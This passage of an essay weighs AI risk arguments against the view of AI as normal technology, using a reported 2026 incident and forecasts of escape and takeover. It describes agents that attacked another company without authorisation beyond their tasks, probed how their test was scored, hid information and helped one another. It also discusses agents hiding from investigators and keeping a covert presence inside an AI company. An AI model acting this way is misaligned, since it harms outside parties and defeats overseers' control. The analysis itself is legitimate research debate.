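METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents which attacked another company without authorisation recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks, and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. This account of their motive is provisional, because the investigators had to rely on AI tools that were often unreliable to read the records.

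The incident fits the revised risk argument well. Unlike the broom, the agents understood their instructions, and their behaviour looks like the product of training that rewards good scores. The incident also came before any catastrophe, as one would expect if progress is continuous. The older version deserves some credit too, because it always included the claim that a system might take harmful steps to reach an ordinary goal.

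Cotra, one of the investigators, was nevertheless surprised. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says she had expected a much smaller incident in which agents stole answers. She thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also expects that within another six months, leading systems will probably be able to keep a hidden presence running inside an AI company. The forecast comes due around the end of February 2027, but it is about what systems will be able to do, so it would not be wrong just because none of them had done it.

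One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This explains much of what happened and implies that clearer limits on the task might fix the problem. It doesn't easily explain Cotra's observation that agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks. If the reader is right, such behaviour should mostly disappear when agents have tasks they can complete honestly. If it persists across very different tasks, the agents probably learned a more general tendency in training.

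The incident is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because they said control was not particularly hard. Their natural reply is that OpenAI had not tried hard enough. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no internet connection. The reply is a testable rescue of their claim. It will prove a good one if well-isolated systems stay contained for years, but not if they keep escaping.

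How much the incident should change anyone's mind depends on how well the rival view explains it, as Dorling showed for the Moon. Suppose someone thinks the revised risk argument and the normal-technology view are equally likely. If such an incident had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now under the risk argument and a 30 per cent chance under the normal-technology view, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the risk argument. If it had a 50 per cent chance under the normal-technology view, the odds become only 1.2 to 1. These figures are invented. Unless people write down their own before an event, each side can choose convenient ones afterwards.

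The table sets this incident beside the other evidence.

| Evidence | Older risk argument | Revised risk argument | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 usually does what people mean, 2023 | Came earlier than MIRI expected | Compatible | Compatible |
| Progress at about 65 per cent of *AI 2027*'s pace, 2025 | Says little about a later jump | Continuous, but slower than forecast | Compatible, because it sets no pace |
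| Ordinary growth and low unemployment, May 2026 | Compatible | Compatible, because *AI 2027* puts the upheaval later | Predicted |
| Agents knowingly exceed their task to beat a test, July 2026 | Partly expected | Expected in kind, though not in scale | Awkward for the claim that control is easy |

"Compatible" appears often because much of the evidence so far fits more than one account. The economic figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of AI's effects, and the attack supports their opponents on whether systems will knowingly do things their makers don't want. Someone could accept both conclusions without contradiction.

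### A prediction that only a catastrophe might confirm

Astronomers could safely search for Vulcan with a telescope, but there may be no equally safe way to test the claim that AI could destroy humanity, because the decisive confirmation would be the disaster itself. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) study a strong version of this claim, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They ask what a formal model would need to include to help evaluate arguments for this version. They take no position on whether it is true, but conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the processes behind such a risk, whether or not the risk is real.

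The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is hard to test, which supports part of Andreessen's complaint but doesn't make the claim false. Supporters also can't treat the lack of a safe test as evidence for the danger. A year without a catastrophe is evidence against the claim only if systems were already capable enough to cause one, and the two sides disagree about when systems will be that capable.

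Smaller incidents are the best available substitute, but using them requires another auxiliary hypothesis, that systems which cheat on tests today will become systems which seize power when they can. Barnett's prediction about AIs that work and trade contradicts this. The reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of the *AI 2027* grading similarly noted that Lifland and Kokotajlo could score their forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can grade the claim that a model has the right goals until something goes badly wrong. The reader hoped that methods for examining the inside of networks would eventually make it possible to measure this.

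### Deciding on precautions before a verdict

Astronomers could wait decades to explain Mercury's orbit because nobody was in danger, but companies and governments have to decide now how to handle AI. Even a perfect record of each side's predictions would not be enough to settle that decision, because judging how well a theory is doing does not determine how to act.

A precaution that would remove a tenth of a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth taking if it costs less than a five-hundredth of what the catastrophe would. For someone who puts the risk at 0.2 per cent, the limit is a five-thousandth. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can therefore agree about many cheap precautions and still disagree about expensive ones. Cappelen and colleagues also note that different reasons for expecting humanity to survive call for different responses, so someone who is counting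 on people to detect and disable dangerous systems should fund better detection.

The best argument for acting early is that the evidence may get worse with time. Cotra thinks the agents in July could easily have hidden more from human investigators if they had tried, and that later agents may be better at hiding what they did. By contrast, astronomers looking for Neptune and Vulcan had better telescopes each decade, and a planet cannot conceal evidence.

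Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best case for restraint, though they mainly discuss people misusing AI. They think an intervention needs more justification if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and some military force, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match leading systems within months. They would rather spread defences across society, so that no single failure is decisive.

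Critics also say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes. One version of this complaint is that such talk has driven hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for that version and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the hype and investment.

The two camps disagree less about policy than about predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary pre-release testing by companies low on their scale of how extraordinary a measure is, and say that, if done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. People who expect a catastrophe also want these tests, and the results would give both sides new evidence.
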